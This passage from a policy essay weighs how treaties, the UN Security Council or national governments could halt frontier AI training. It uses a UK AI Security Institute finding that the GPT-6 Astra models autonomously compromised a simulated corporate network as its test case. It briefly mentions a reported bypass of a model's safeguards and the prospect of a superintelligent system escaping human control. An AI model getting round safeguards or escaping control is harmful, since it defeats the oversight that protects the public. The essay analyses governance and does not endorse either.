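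Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that explicit conditions strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. This argument is reasonable when the violator is a small state secretly training a banned model, but much less convincing when it is the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a less violent alternative from earlier work, in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any signatory could halt development without a vote by withholding its key. But the tamper-resistant hardware for such controls is still at an early stage, and a government might withhold its key during an unrelated trade dispute.

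### A finding that could have been a trigger

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a finding on 1 December 2026 about two models made by the American company OpenAI. The finding is an example of how a trigger might work.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August OpenAI reported that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It released the model on 3 September with stronger protections and confirmed the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026).

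The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute said the results supported the "Critical" rating.

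*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. The test result did not require anyone to stop training AI models.

The legal part of what follows is hypothetical. Suppose that the United States, China, the United Kingdom and most other countries had joined a treaty with these rules:

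1. The trigger is a model that can compromise a well-protected network without human help.
2. The AI Security Institute decides whether a model has met it.
3. All members must then stop training more capable models until they agree on adequate safeguards.

The United States could first dispute the finding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found limits to the model's abilities. Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the "Elite" category.

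Testing a model without safeguards is reasonable if the treaty is about what the model can do, because someone who steals it may be able to remove the safeguards. The setup error is a better objection, but the institute could correct it and repeat the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took less than six hours. Investigators of a massacre, by contrast, cannot repeat the event to settle a doubt about the evidence.

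OpenAI had already given Astra the same rating, which would make the finding harder for Washington to reject. But a company that expected a "Critical" rating to stop its work would have a strong reason not to publish one. It could also refuse to give the institute a version without safeguards. The treaty would therefore have to treat a refusal of access as grounds for a halt. MIRI's draft similarly lets the technical body deny permission for a training run if it does not get enough access to the data.

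### If the Security Council had to order the halt

The United Kingdom could circulate a draft resolution on 2 December. The Security Council would have to determine that further training was a threat to the peace before it could impose a halt under Chapter VII. The United States could veto the resolution even if the other fourteen members voted in favour. The General Assembly could then recommend a halt, but OpenAI could continue training.

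This would be a harder case than the Syrian referral, in which Russia and China were protecting another government. The United States would be protecting one of its own companies and, as its leaders might see it, its own military and economic position. The closest precedent is its 1986 veto of a resolution calling for compliance with the Nicaragua judgment.

The United States might not veto a halt. A president frightened by the finding might accept one that also bound Chinese companies, but China would have to agree. The two governments might also bargain over exemptions, perhaps for military projects, as the United States did for its soldiers before the Darfur referral. The Council could make such a deal binding on every UN member, but it could not act if either government refused.

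### If a majority of treaty members could order it

If two-thirds of the members voting could instead order the halt, as in the OPCW's Conference, the United States could not block the decision alone. With 120 states voting for or against, 80 votes in favor would be enough.

The American government would then have to make OpenAI obey, and it might lack the legal power to do so. According to a 2026 Just Security article, the administration could not require permits for AI models unless an existing law or a new one authorized it. Congress would probably have to pass such a law before the treaty took effect, since a debate after the finding could last longer than the training run.

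If Washington refused, suspending its voting rights would probably achieve as little as suspending Syria's did. Restricting its supply of chips would have more effect. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, and the most advanced machines for making them come from the Netherlands. But American companies could keep using the chips they already had, so an embargo would affect later training runs more than the current one. Taiwan would also be reluctant to take part because it relies on American weapons for its defence.

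The OPCW's members took a year to suspend Syria's rights after their investigators' first report, but an AI treaty could set a deadline of a week. It would be much harder to persuade the United States and China to join a treaty under which other states could outvote them. Both accepted that risk in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but neither expected its future power to depend on chemical weapons.

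### If the halt began by default

Under a third rule, training would have to stop 72 hours after the finding, on 4 December, unless the members voted to let it continue. Sanctions on Iran were restored under the same principle, and the WTO uses it to adopt trade rulings. The United States would have to win a vote for its companies to keep training, and it could not use a veto to prevent the halt.

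Under a treaty that copied the Iranian procedure exactly, any permanent member could veto a resolution to resume training, so China could keep a halt on American companies in place for years. The US Senate would be very unlikely to approve such a treaty. A more acceptable version would let a majority end the halt, or make it expire after 60 days unless a new test confirmed the danger.

A government that could not block the halt would have more reason to prevent the finding. The United States could forbid its companies to share models with the institute, or object that British officials should not decide what American companies may do. An international panel would avoid that objection, but governments could block appointments to it, as they did with the WTO's appeal court and the expert panel on Iran.

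### Why the finding would have come too late

Even a halt within 72 hours could have stopped only the successors to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already released both models when the institute published its finding, and GPT-6 Astra had been available for almost three months.

The results also gave little warning, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy and the next major model succeeded every time. A treaty with that test as its only trigger would not have been triggered until a model already had the capability. Easier tests would have been more useful. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

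MIRI's draft avoids some of this delay by limiting compute, which inspectors can check before training starts. But compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Tech Policy Press calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk", because developers can keep a run just below the limit, and further training that uses little compute can change what a finished model can do.

More efficient training methods also weaken a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval. The draft therefore lets officials lower the limits and bans research that would make training more efficient. This research is much harder to detect than a data centre, and banning it would restrict what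 scientists can study and publish.

A treaty could use compute to decide which training runs to monitor and test results to decide which to stop. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can already ask for copies of a model at intermediate stages of training. If it tested those copies, it could make a finding before the developer had a finished product to sell.

### What the US government did in June 2026

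On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that provided for a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public for 19 days and restored them on 1 July.

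The effect soon reached other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because companies now know what may happen if they refuse a "voluntary" request.

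No international body has acted on a finding about AI this quickly. The government needed no other country's vote, and it had power over Anthropic because the company was American. But the controls only removed finished models from the market and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

The government also acted without a proper finding. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it apparently made the decision after Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards, with no formal test or agreed threshold to support it. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the government was responding to a danger or punishing an opponent.

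The Center for American Progress accepts that the measure may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. The James Madison Institute is more sceptical of regulation and warns that any such "choke point" will become a political tool for a later administration. This is a serious objection to national controls, and an international body would also be subject to politics. Published tests and a right of appeal would make abuse easier to see, but appeals would have to be quick, or the halt would last longer than the evidence justified.

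The framework was still secret in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. If it does, the US government could stop the British institute from making any finding.

A government's power to halt training also ends at its border. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models (those anyone can download), including leading Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that expects to lose its lead has a reason to keep its own halts short.

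### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. He wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree to it during the United Kingdom's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
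- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal contains no enforcement procedure and does not specify a trigger, a body to make findings, a vote or a penalty. "Step in" could include halting a training run, but Burnham did not say who would have the power to order a halt. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may be more specific.

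The G20 works by consensus, and its members include all five permanent members of the Security Council. Its declarations are political commitments and do not bind states as a treaty does. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

The compact could still help with the finding if it gave independent experts a right to test models without a developer's permission. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has told Burnham that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Regular access to new models would let experts check whether the methods were improving,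 but governments would still have to decide what to do if they were not.

### How far the comparison with atrocities holds

In some ways, a halt to AI training would be harder to obtain than action on an atrocity. Syria and Myanmar had no veto and relied on other countries to protect them. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and each country can veto a resolution aimed at its own companies.

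Action to halt AI training would also have to come much faster. Even the referral of Libya took eleven days, and the other routes took months or years. Prosecutors could still use the IIIM's evidence on Syria years later, but preserving evidence about an AI model would do little good if the developer had already trained a more dangerous one.

Other differences would make a halt easier to achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in all, and that the most advanced work depends on a few hundred people. Large training runs need expensive chips from a handful of suppliers. A government can find a data centre more easily than establish who gave an order in a civil war.

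Halting AI training would not require proof of intent. The Gambia nearly lost its case against Myanmar over intent, but a test of an AI model only has to show what the model can do. MIRI's draft goes further by including a presumption that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

A halt is also easier to reverse than a prison sentence, so a lower standard of proof could be fair. The ICJ's interim orders on Myanmar required much less proof than its final judgment. An AI treaty could likewise allow a 30-day pause on reasonable grounds and require stronger evidence to extend it. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can similarly change the treaty's limits at once in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the Council approves it.

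Advocates of a halt can also argue that AI would endanger the accused government too. Assad had nothing to gain from a referral that might send him to prison, but an American or Chinese president who believed a superintelligent system could escape human control would want to stop it whichever country was building it. On this view, governments have not agreed to a halt mainly because they do not yet believe the warnings, and they need a treaty ready for when they do. Waiting would also make inspection harder, as chips spread and training becomes cheaper.

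Sceptics reply that a model can have a dangerous capability without causing harm. Astra can attack networks, but companies can also use such a model to find and fix their own security weaknesses, and OpenAI released it with protections. They argue that a halt would delay useful work in medicine and science, and that enforcing it would give governments extensive powers over chips, researchers and publication. A halt would also reward any country that cheated successfully, and the United States and China might have little need for a treaty if they trusted each other enough to prevent this.

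The last point is too strong, because rivals have often used inspections to make agreements work without much trust, as the Soviet Union and the United States did with nuclear missiles. But those inspectors were counting large weapons that took years to build, while AI inspectors would have to check what chips were calculating and what researchers were studying. The sceptics are also right that the ease of reversing a halt is a good argument for stopping for a few weeks, but a much weaker one for the halt of possibly decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.
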